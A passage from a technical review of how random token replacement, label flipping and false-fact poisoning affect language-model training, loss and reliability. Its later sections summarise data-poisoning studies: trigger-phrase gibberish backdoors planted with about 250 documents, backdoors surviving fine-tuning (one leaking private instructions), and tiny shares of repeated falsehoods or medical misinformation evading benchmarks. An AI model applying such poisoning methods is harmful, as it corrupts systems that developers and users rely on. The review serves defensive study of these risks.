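The number λ sets the weight of the second loss. Over five seeds, masking lowered the average validation loss by about 0.006 nats in a 72-million-parameter model and 0.03 in a 1.4-billion-parameter one. The paper estimates that, for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. That estimate extrapolates to an infinitely large model. The second loss also adds computation at every step. The paper didn't test replacement, which might do better or worse than masking in a well-tuned model.

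Shin and Kim found some evidence that random token replacement helps even when combined with stronger weight decay. When they raised the decay from 0.1 to 0.5, replacement still removed 46% of the rise in loss after the minimum on Korean web text and 39% on code. It also lowered the minimum loss on the Korean text, but not on the code. They tried only these two decay values, so replacement might help less against a fully tuned baseline.

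### Tolerance to damaged prompts

Training on noisy inputs can also help when prompts are damaged. Xu and colleagues looked at the tokens on which masking helped most and found that the preceding text often contained rare names, mixed scripts or broken web markup. The tokens themselves were often common, such as "and" or a comma.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested this more directly with a four-million-parameter model that continues number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They first trained it only on clean sequences. It still gave the right next number 95% of the time when they replaced 10% of the numbers in the prompt with zeros, but only 23% of the time when they replaced half.

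They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sequences with different shares of zeros, always with the correct numbers as targets. After fine-tuning with 50% zeros, accuracy fell to one half at 90% corruption, the highest level they tested, instead of at 40%. Accuracy on clean prompts was almost unchanged, at 99.7% instead of 99.9%. With 70% zeros, tolerance improved less and clean accuracy fell to 92.2%. With 90% zeros, clean accuracy was 60.0%.

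The best rate for language is probably much lower than 50%, because a sentence with half its words missing may have lost its meaning, while a few surviving numbers can reveal the rule of an arithmetic sequence. This experiment is also closer to masking than to random replacement, because a zero is easier to recognise as damage than a random number from the same range.

Garg and Beck also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on damaged questions. This generally made the model more robust to missing, replaced and misspelled words, most clearly when it had to find an answer in a passage. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, and no single level of corruption was best for every task.

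### When replacement helps and when it harms

The best replacement rate depends on which loss the developer cares about. Shin and Kim varied the rate on Korean web text, with these changes in loss:

| Replacement rate | Change in final loss | Change in minimum loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| 10% | −0.78 | −0.09 |
| 15% | −0.93 | −0.06 |
| 20% | −1.09 | −0.04 |
| 30% | −1.36 | −0.02 |
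| 50% | −1.85 | +0.10 |

A 50% replacement rate gives the best final loss but the worst minimum loss. A rate of about 5% to 15% is better for a developer who plans to keep the best version of the model. The differences within that range are too small to rank the rates with three seeds.

Random token replacement is unlikely to help when the text is very predictable. On the artificial source, it raised the final loss by 0.23 nats at the most predictable setting and lowered it by 3.35 nats at the least predictable. The census records were the only real corpus with a higher final loss, and they were also the most repetitive. The compression program gzip shrank them to 4.9% of their original size, while none of 64 other collections of prose and code that Shin and Kim measured went below 9.2%.

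One harmed corpus isn't enough to establish a threshold. System logs at 6.3% and road-accident records at 6.8% were not harmed, and several other measures of predictability did not single out the census records. The shrinkage formula doesn't explain the harm either. About 99% of the random draws were tokens that never occur in the census corpus, so the model could easily recognise them as noise. Shin and Kim estimate that shrinkage adds only 0.004 nats to the loss, but the minimum loss rose by 0.06.

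The effect of model size is unclear. On Korean web text, replacement lowered the minimum loss by 0.15 nats in a model with 134 million parameters and by 0.06 nats in one with 336 million. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gain from masking grew with model size. They tuned the weight decay for each size and had over ten times as much text, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Neither team trained a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

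Random tokens stored in a poisoned dataset do not bring these benefits. They are wrong targets as well as wrong inputs, and they stay the same on every pass. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, extra training steps on stored random sequences raised the loss on clean data.

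## What happens to reliability beyond the average loss?

A model's average loss can stay almost unchanged while its output becomes much less reliable. Loss measures how well the model predicts the next token in existing text. When the model generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, so one bad token can spoil what follows. Rare facts and unusual prompts also make up so little of the validation text that a model can fail on them completely with almost no effect on the average.

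### Random tokens in generated text

With 1% random tokens scattered through every training document, an ideal model's loss on clean text rises by at most 0.01 nats, but about one in 100 of the tokens it generates is random. A sample of n tokens contains at least one random token with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

For 100 tokens and ρ = 1%, this is 63%.

| Wrong-token share | Largest rise in loss | Chance of a random token in 100 tokens | In 1,000 tokens |
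|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 nats | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.010 nats | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.051 nats | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

The damage is easier to see if a clean model scores the samples. Yuan and colleagues' clean model had a loss about 13 nats higher on random tokens than on real ones. If 1% of a sample's tokens were random, the clean model's average loss on it would be about 0.13 nats higher, which is 13 times the rise in the noisy model's validation loss. The actual difference would be larger, because each random token also makes the next few tokens harder to predict.

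This calculation applies only to scattered noise. If 1% of documents are pure gibberish and the rest are clean, an ideal model without a prompt generates gibberish 1% of the time and clean text otherwise. With even one ordinary word as a prompt, it almost never generates gibberish.

### How sampling settings remove random tokens

Developers usually restrict which tokens a model can draw. For example, top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to p, and drops the rest. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 1% uniform noise gives each token a probability of 0.0000002. Plausible tokens are each far more likely and together hold about 99% of the probability, so a cutoff of p = 0.95 removes practically all the random tokens.

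Top-p sampling works less well when the noise share is larger than 1 − p. With p = 0.95 and 10% noise, the plausible words hold only 90% of the probability, so the sampler must keep some random tokens to reach 95%. About 5% of the draws are still random.

Lowering the temperature T also helps. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. In the ferry example, "harbour" has a probability of about 0.297 at 1% noise. At a temperature of 0.5, the noise on all 50,257 tokens together has less than one forty-millionth of the weight of "harbour". At 0.8, the noise has less than a thousandth of that weight.

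Noise from a small vocabulary is harder to remove. If the 1% of noise comes from only five tokens, each has a probability of 0.2%. That is higher than the probability of many sensible words, so top-p sampling may keep the noise tokens. A temperature of 0.5 would cut them to about 0.02% of draws in the ferry example. Neither setting helps with a wrong word that has a high probability, such as a false answer the model has seen many times.

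### Errors in long reasoning chains

A stray word in a story does little harm, but a wrong number in the middle of a calculation usually makes the answer wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no later step corrects it, a 50-step calculation is right 61% of the time and a 200-step calculation only 13%.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested how noisy training data affects such chains. They trained small transformers to multiply a list of numbers that were each +1 or −1. Some training examples gave only the answer, while the rest also showed the running product after each number. The models quickly learned to work through the running products, but on long lists they could not learn to give the answer directly, so their answers without the steps were guesses that were right half the time.

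The team added noise in two ways. Final-token noise reverses the sign of the final answer with probability η. All-token noise reverses each running product with probability η, and the next product builds on the wrong one. A single error then carries through to the answer unless another error cancels it. With d numbers, the working ends in the right answer with probability

(1 + (1 − 2η)ᵈ)/2

The table applies the team's formulas to lists of 50 numbers when a quarter of the training examples show the working. The last column shows the rise in an ideal model's loss per token on clean working.

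| Noise in training | Working ends in the right answer | All sampled answers that are right | Rise in loss on clean working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.5% | 0 |
| Final token, 10% | 90% | 60% | 0.002 nats |
| All tokens, 1% | 68% | 55% | 0.010 nats |
| All tokens, 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.105 nats |

With 1% noise in all tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.01 nats, but the accuracy of the working falls from 100% to 68%. The team's training runs matched the accuracy formulas. This task is unusually forgiving because a second error can cancel the first, which doesn't happen in most calculations.

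Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, should keep this noise out of the working, because the right product is still much more probable than the wrong one at every step. But in these experiments, it could also make models skip the working. Even with clean data, models gave short answers under greedy decoding when fewer than a third of their training examples showed working, and they were right only about half the time.

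The threshold of one third comes from the first token. The working always begins with the first number in the list, and half of the short guesses equal that number. If a share p of examples shows the working, continuing after that token is more probable than stopping only if p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. Below this threshold, greedy decoding stops after the first token, so an evaluation that uses only this method can miss a skill that appears in samples.

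Tsilivis and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training rewards the right ones. Even after 10% all-token noise, when sampled answers were no better than guesses, at least one combination of algorithm and sampling temperature produced a model that solved the task. This took moderately more samples than after clean training, and training was more likely to fail at high sampling temperatures. The team did not explain the recovery. The models may still have got most individual steps right, and the rewards may have made those steps more probable. However, the rewards came from a program that always identified correct answers, and many real tasks have no such program.

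Other experiments suggest that errors carried into later steps do more harm than isolated ones. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on 20,000 examples of worked arithmetic, adding errors to the working but not to the questions. When they changed random digits after computing the working, the model still learned addition perfectly with 70% of the digits changed in every example, and failed only at 90%. When they changed numbers during the computation, so that later steps used the wrong values, the model failed on every task once the error rate exceeded 50%. On the task of finding a list's median, it could no longer divide by two reliably once the error rate exceeded 30%.

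Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model can work around an isolated mistake by looking back at several earlier steps, but that once an error carries forward, all the later steps are unreliable. Including the working in the training data also gave some protection. When they trained the model on answers alone, accuracy at addition fell steadily to zero as the share of corrupted examples rose to 100%.

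### Fewer stored facts

Forgetting rare facts hardly changes the average loss. Suppose one token in 500 completes a rare fact, and the model's probability for the right token falls from 50% to 0.3%. The loss on these tokens rises by about 5 nats, but the average over all tokens rises by only about 0.01 nats.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, universities and employers, and calculated how many bits of this information a model had stored. GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100.

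In the next experiment, junk made up seven eighths of all tokens. The junk consisted of biographies drawn from 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. The models still saw every useful fact 100 times, but they stored up to 20 times less of this information. Longer training helped. After 300 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored a third as much as models that had seen each fact 100 times without junk. After 1,000 exposures, the gap had shrunk to a factor of 1.3. When the junk repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no harm.

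Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the damage by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography. At 100 exposures, the damage fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures the models stored as much as they had after 100 exposures without junk. They compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page, from which a model could learn which sources are rich in facts.

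Random tokens would probably do less damage than this junk, which was fluent and had the same format as the useful text. A model can recognise gibberish after a few tokens, and once it has learned the noise distribution, it can't lower its loss on new gibberish by storing more information. If the same random sequences were repeated many times, though, the model could lower its loss by memorising them. Each token drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary contains 15.6 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, memorising 1,000 of them would take up about 7,800 parameters.

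Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, that recall can disappear abruptly. They mixed similar biographies with educational web text. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mix, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, recall was still close to zero even after they extended training until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Longer training had helped much more in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

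Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model lowers its total loss most by storing whatever reduces it most per unit of capacity. If biographies are a small part of the mix, each stored fact reduces the total loss only slightly, and a small model does better by using that capacity for web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so it begins to store biographies when they make up a smaller share of the mix. A small test model can therefore recall almost none of the facts from a mix in which a larger model would learn most of them.

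The web text in this experiment was useful, so the result shows competition between good sources, not damage from noise. But corruption that overwrites much of a small factual source could have a similar effect, causing recall to collapse instead of falling in proportion to the missing text.

### Later tests of marking sources

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source marking on real web pages. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens had the same average score on ten tasks as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Scrambled domain names also worked, which suggests the main benefit comes from grouping pages by source.

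The same experiment shows how poorly loss can predict task scores. The marked model had a perplexity of 13.3 and the ordinary model with more data had 12.9, a difference of 0.03 nats in loss, yet both averaged 56.7% on the tasks. An ordinary model trained on 160 billion tokens had a perplexity of 13.2, slightly lower than the marked model's, but averaged only 55.7%. The team ran each setting once.

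Source marking doesn't always help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels sped up training, while broad ones made no noticeable difference. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that marking improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones, because the models became worse at inferring the hidden source from a short prompt. None of these later tests measured how many facts a model stores when its training data contains junk, so they support Allen-Zhu and Li's remedy only indirectly.

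### Gibberish that appears only after a trigger

Gibberish can also do targeted harm in amounts far too small to affect the average loss. Souly and colleagues, in a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data, and ran every configuration with three seeds, for 72 models in total.

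To test the backdoor, they generated text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared its perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models still produced normal text.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if that many wrong tokens were scattered through the clean text, an ideal model's loss would rise by at most 0.0000016 nats. The variation between random seeds in Guo and colleagues' clean runs is hundreds of times larger, so an ordinary comparison of validation losses could not reveal the backdoor.

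The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both. One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it adds hardly any examples of normal text after the trigger. Further training on clean data can still weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switched the output from English to German, and at least 1,700 more steps on clean data gradually made it less effective.

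Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Does the damage survive post-training?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that a gibberish backdoor can survive fine-tuning. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO). After both stages, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the perplexity of their output was indistinguishable from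 that of clean models.

The backdoor still clearly survived when the team reduced the poison to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so the two attacks needed similar amounts of gibberish even though the percentages differ.

At 0.1%, two other attacks had measurable effects after post-training. One made models repeat their private instructions, and the other, which needed no trigger, biased their answers to particular comparisons. A third attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect. The models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, so post-training did not cause this failure.

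More recent results on persistence are also mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors that survived clean post-training in agents with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, although one of its two poisoning designs was much weaker. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that planted preferences also faded during fine-tuning, and that larger models retained proportionally less of them.

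### What to measure besides loss

Task accuracy is the most direct measure to add to average loss. It can move in the opposite direction from loss, as it did for one of Ru and colleagues' noisy models. The tests should include multi-step problems of several lengths, because an accuracy gap that widens with length is a sign that errors carry forward from one step to the next.

Factual recall requires exact answers, such as a birth date or a place name. Developers should group the facts they test by how often they appear in the training text, since a model can lose rare facts and keep common ones. A single average over well-known facts would not show that loss.

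Developers can generate one set of samples at a temperature of 1 without truncation and another with the settings that users will have. The first set shows how much noise the model has learned, and the second shows how much of it reaches users. A separate clean model can score both. If a failure occurs in only one sample in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

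Developers should test models on rare inputs, including unusual names, less common languages and broken markup, and report the loss on each separately. They should repeat these tests after post-training. In the agent experiments, the backdoor rarely worked right after pre-training because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which it appeared.

Even thorough testing is unlikely to find an unknown trigger by chance, since a three-token trigger drawn from GPT-2's vocabulary could be any of about 127 trillion sequences. Zhang, Rando and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant their own harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates and check which ones survive training. This would measure how vulnerable the training process is, but it wouldn't reveal whether someone else had planted a trigger.

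## How well does random replacement stand in for label flipping and semantic tampering?

Random replacement is a good stand-in for mistakes that differ from one example to the next, such as labels flipped at random among many classes, but a poor one for a falsehood that many documents repeat. Random errors rarely match, so the truth usually remains the most common answer. A few hundred matching false statements, however, can outnumber the true ones without visibly changing the average loss.

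### The case for the stand-in

All three kinds of corruption take up space in the dataset that good text could have filled. When Guo and colleagues trained on random sequences, most of the rise in loss came from the missing good text, so random tokens can show roughly how the average loss responds to a shortage of good data. This estimate will usually be too high for text that is fluent but false, because such text still teaches grammar and vocabulary.

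Subramanyam and colleagues tested the stand-in more directly in Appendix E of their paper. They used a pretrained model to turn clean samples and their corrupted copies into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity fell almost linearly as the noise increased. They concluded that their quality score "effectively captures the loss of semantic information".

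However, almost any corruption would produce that line. An untouched sample has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself. If corrupted samples have an average similarity of s, and a share η of the samples is corrupted, the average over the whole dataset is

(1 − η) × 1 + η × s = 1 − η(1 − s)

This average falls linearly with η for any s below 1. With an illustrative s of 0.4, it is 0.94 at 10% corruption and 0.70 at 50%. The check therefore shows that overwriting half of a text's tokens changes its embedding, as expected. It doesn't show that the change resembles a flipped label or a false fact.

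The team's own theory, described earlier, also predicts different effects for the two kinds of corruption. When 25% of the samples are corrupted, it predicts that 75% of the data remains effective under token noise but only 25% under flipped two-class labels.

Label flipping and random replacement also differ in which parts of an example they change. Zhao and colleagues separate attacks that alter only the labels, only the inputs, or both. Label flipping alters only the labels, while random replacement in ordinary training alters both.

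### Random errors scatter and consistent errors add up

Suppose that a classification task has K possible labels, and someone changes a share η of them, choosing evenly among the K − 1 wrong ones. The true label then has a probability of 1 − η, and each wrong label has η/(K − 1). The true label stays the most likely one as long as

η < (K − 1)/K

The limit is 50% with two labels, 90% with ten, and 99.998% with GPT-2's vocabulary. If every flip goes to the same wrong label, the limit is 50% however many labels there are.

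Most real errors fall between these extremes. If the most common wrong answer makes up a share c of all errors, the correct answer remains the most common overall as long as η < 1/(1 + c).

| How the errors are spread | c | Share of errors at which the truth loses first place |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary | 0.00002 | 99.998% |
| Evenly over nine wrong labels | 0.11 | 90% |
| Half of them agree | 0.5 | 67% |
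| All of them agree | 1 | 50% |

The limit applies to the examples about one question, which may be a tiny part of the dataset. Suppose a billion-token dataset contains 200 statements that an island ferry leaves at noon, and an attacker adds 250 statements that it leaves at nine. At 40 tokens each, the added statements total 10,000 tokens, or 0.001% of the dataset. If the model weights every statement equally, it answers "nine" with probability 250/450, or about 56%.

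Replacing 0.001% of all tokens at random would have almost no effect on this fact, because the chance of overwriting the departure time in even one of the 200 true statements is about 1 in 500.

A harsher comparison keeps the 250 added statements but ends each with a random token instead of "nine". The probability of "noon" is then 44%, the same as under the attack. But the random tokens rarely match, so the most common wrong answer probably appears no more than twice, giving it a probability of about 0.4% at most. A model that always picks its most probable token therefore answers "noon" in this case and "nine" under the attack.

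The validation loss on "noon" is 0.81 nats in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Lowering the sampling temperature widens the difference in output. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "noon" rises to 99.4% when the errors are scattered, but under the attack the probability of "nine" rises to 61%. Settings that remove random tokens from the output therefore strengthen a repeated falsehood if it is already in the majority.

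### Do trained models follow the counts?

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models weigh contradictory statements by frequency. The training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong worked solution. In one version the errors were random, and in another one false rule per problem type produced all the errors.

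Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent rule. The second score is slightly low because the false solutions were shorter, and on solutions of equal length it was 49.3%. The model therefore had a slight bias towards true solutions when the errors were random, but not when they were consistent.

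Smaller models, with 3.5 to 26 million parameters, did not favor correct solutions even when the errors were random. They also assigned some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers their scores, so the comparison between model sizes is not very reliable.

Another of Krestnikov's experiments shows the scattering effect directly. The share of wrong solutions stayed at half, while the number of false rules they followed varied from one to ten. The rule for each problem was picked at random. The table gives the results for the smallest model.

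| Number of false rules | Correct solution rated above one wrong solution | Correct solution's share against all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

The last column doesn't rise, so Krestnikov withdrew an earlier interpretation of the middle column as a growing preference for the truth. The model had only spread the probability it gave to wrong solutions over more candidates. This is still very useful to someone who sees only the model's top answer, and random replacement spreads that probability almost as widely as possible.

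Consistency doesn't fully explain the results. One false rule added a constant to the first multiplication and left the other steps correct. The rule was perfectly consistent, yet the correct solution still had a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

Errors also don't have to be identical to do harm. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov varied how one wrong solution was chosen from a fixed set for the training text. When the choice followed a pattern that the model could learn, the correct solution's share went from 55% to 43%, although it still outweighed the chosen wrong solution. An attacker could therefore vary the false answer from question to question, as long as the model can predict which one comes next.

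### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) compared the effects of several kinds of wrong answer on 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers in 11,265 instruction-answer pairs and left the instructions unchanged. Corrupting only the answers is close to label flipping, except that a whole answer is changed instead of a label.

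They made four kinds of corrupted answer. The first reversed the order of the characters, and the second reversed the order of the words. The third, called irrelevant, was the correct answer to a different question. For the fourth, called counterfactual, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a fluent but factually wrong answer in the requested format, such as a list of the three smallest countries when the question asked for the largest. They tested the reversals on all 23 models and the other two kinds on the 12 that already had instruction training.

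Another Gemini model judged the answers to 2,018 test questions. Before the corrupted training, the 12 instruction-trained models had an average accuracy of 81%.

| Corruption | Accuracy after training | How often the models copied the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Characters reversed | Near 0% from 25% corruption | Nearly always, from 25% corruption |
| Words reversed | About 45% at 25% corruption, then lower | Nearly always, from 25% corruption |
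| Irrelevant answers | Falls gradually from 80% to 0% | Nearly always only at 100% corruption |
| Counterfactual answers | About 25%, even at high corruption | Levels off at about 70% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both kinds of answer are grammatical. Irrelevant answers vary widely, since each question could receive any of more than 11,000 others. Even with 75% of the answers mismatched, the models' responses had an embedding similarity of 75% to 85% with the correct answers. At 100%, the similarity fell below 15%. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini showed the same drop on METEOR, a measure of shared words, from 33.0 to 6.9. The (K − 1)/K rule predicts this pattern for a very large K.

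Counterfactual answers share a pattern of following the format but contradicting the content. Many models had learned this pattern at 25% corruption. Frequency alone would not explain this, since a model that matched its training data would give counterfactual answers only a quarter of the time. Part of the excess may come from the judge's definition, which could include ordinary mistakes in the right format, but the low accuracy is harder to explain this way.

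These results also show that embedding similarity is a weak check on how well random replacement stands in for other kinds of poisoning. Counterfactual training reduced accuracy from 81% to about 25%. Yet the models' answers still had a similarity of 75% to 80% with the correct ones at every level of corruption, compared with an average of 76% before training.

Scaria and colleagues report a "capability curse", in which larger models learned the counterfactual pattern more readily. The clearest evidence is the steady increase with size within the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They also point out that Phi-4-mini lost the most accuracy, but it had more room to fall because it started highest, at 96.6%.

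Random replacement also doesn't represent reversed answers. These contain only genuine words or letters, but they all follow the same rule, so the models learned it quickly. Reversing characters does more harm than reversing words, probably because the tokenizer splits a string such as "ruobrah" into unfamiliar pieces. The team restored the responses to normal order before judging them, so accuracy measures whether a model could compose a correct answer backwards.

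### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

The harm random errors do can also depend greatly on what they disturb. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long worked solutions to mathematics problems. They damaged the solutions in different ways and measured the average score on four mathematics tests.

| Training solutions | Average score |
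|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps taken from other solutions | 52.0% |
| 100% of steps taken from other solutions | 44.5% |

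The first score is recalculated from the four tests, which don't average to the 56.7% given in the paper's table. With this correction, the fully shuffled solutions appear to make the model slightly better rather than slightly worse.

The digit results fit the rule for ten labels. Li and colleagues drew each replacement from all ten digits, so one in ten restored the original. When they replaced 70% of the digits, the correct digit still had a probability of 37%, and each wrong digit had 7%. When they replaced every digit, all ten had a probability of 10%. The score collapsed at this point, where 90% of the digits were wrong, exactly the (K − 1)/K limit.

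Shuffling 67% of the steps did more harm than randomising 70% of the digits, although it introduced no wrong tokens. Steps taken from other solutions did even more harm, although each was correct and fluent. Counting wrong tokens would therefore be a poor way to rank these datasets by harm, because it would put them in the wrong order.

Shuffling is random too, but its damage did not average out, perhaps partly because the misplaced steps had something in common. Many steps in these solutions begin with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which make sense only after earlier work. After shuffling, solutions often began with these words. The fine-tuned model learned this pattern and began more than 92% of its responses by reconsidering something it hadn't yet written. A random procedure can therefore teach a consistent error if the misplaced pieces resemble each other, which uniformly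 drawn tokens don't.

The tests are small, so minor differences in the table mean little. On the hardest one, each problem counts for about 3.3 percentage points, and three problems account for more than half of the gap between 66.3% and 62.0%. The model also knew arithmetic before fine-tuning, and the random digits contained no consistent wrong rule for it to learn. A consistent substitution, such as writing 1 for every 7, would be a harder test of the model's robustness.

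*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports a similar tolerance to semantic errors. A two-billion-parameter model lost 5 percentage points of accuracy when 25% of its training solutions contained flaws such as invented formulas and false lemmas, and 9 points when all of them did. The flaws were another model's mistakes, which probably vary from problem to problem. The result supports using random replacement as a stand-in for accidental errors in reasoning data, but provides little evidence about a false formula that appears in every solution.

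### Medical misinformation

A 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues comes closest to a real attack with false facts. The researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety service. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the dataset increased harmful completions by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

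This is the same share as in the ferry example, and the explanation is probably similar. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre, describes the attacks as selectively targeting medical topics. If a topic takes up 0.001% of the clean data, adding the same amount of false text about it makes half of the training text on that topic false.

Replacing 0.001% of tokens with random ones would raise an ideal model's loss by at most 0.00001 nats, even if the replacements were spread across every document. It would also leave the medical facts almost unchanged. A developer who tested only with random replacement would conclude that 0.001% corruption is harmless, which would be correct for random corruption.

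The 4.8% increase is modest and comes from prompts designed to bring out harmful answers. The unchanged benchmark scores are more worrying. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data also scored close to clean ones on general medical benchmarks. As with gibberish backdoors, an average over many questions can hide severe damage to performance on a few.

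### Wrong labels in image generators

Label flipping can even improve an image generator. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. They trained some on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and others on captioned photographs. The team gave between 2.5% and 20% of the images a random class label or another image's caption, then compared the resulting models with models trained on clean data.

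Corruption of up to 7.5% made the generated images more varied and brought their statistics closer to those of real photographs. In models trained with captions, the images also matched their prompts better. Most measures got worse at higher levels of corruption, though some stayed better than with clean data. The improvements appeared in several model designs and remained after fine-tuning for other tasks.

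This seems to contradict the harm that wrong answers do to language models. But unlike a classifier, whose target is the label, an image generator takes the label as input and produces the image, so a wrong label damages the input and leaves the target genuine. Random replacement helped language models when it, too, damaged only the input.

The mathematics is similar as well. If a share η of images receive a random label and the classes are equally common, the model learns to produce images for the label y according to

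Q(image | y) = (1 − η)P(image | y) + ηP(image)

Noisy inputs pull a language model towards the average in the same way. Chen, Han and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that slight noise in the representation of the label makes the generated images more diverse. They attribute the benefit to the model copying its training images less closely. They can also improve models by adding noise to this representation during training, without giving any image a wrong label.

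Image generators also have a way to remove scattered label noise from their output. At each step, classifier-free guidance compares the model's prediction for the label with its prediction for no label, then exaggerates the difference by a factor s. In the ideal case, this samples images in proportion to

P(image) × [Q(image | y) / P(image)]^s

Suppose that 5% of the ImageNet labels are random and that the model can distinguish all 1,000 classes. Without guidance (s = 1), about 5% of the images generated for "goldfinch" show something else. With s = 2, the formula reduces this to about 3 in a million. Consistent errors are again much harder to remove. If the mislabelled 5% were all sparrows, the same guidance would leave about 0.3% sparrows, roughly 1,000 times as many errors.

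Chen, Han and colleagues also tested less uniform errors, flipping labels in only some classes in one test and having GPT-4 corrupt the captions in another. Slight corruption still helped. Neither test repeated the same falsehood about one subject. Their main measures also evaluate the generated images as a whole, so a model that always drew sparrows for "goldfinch" could still score well.

### Choosing what to test with random tokens

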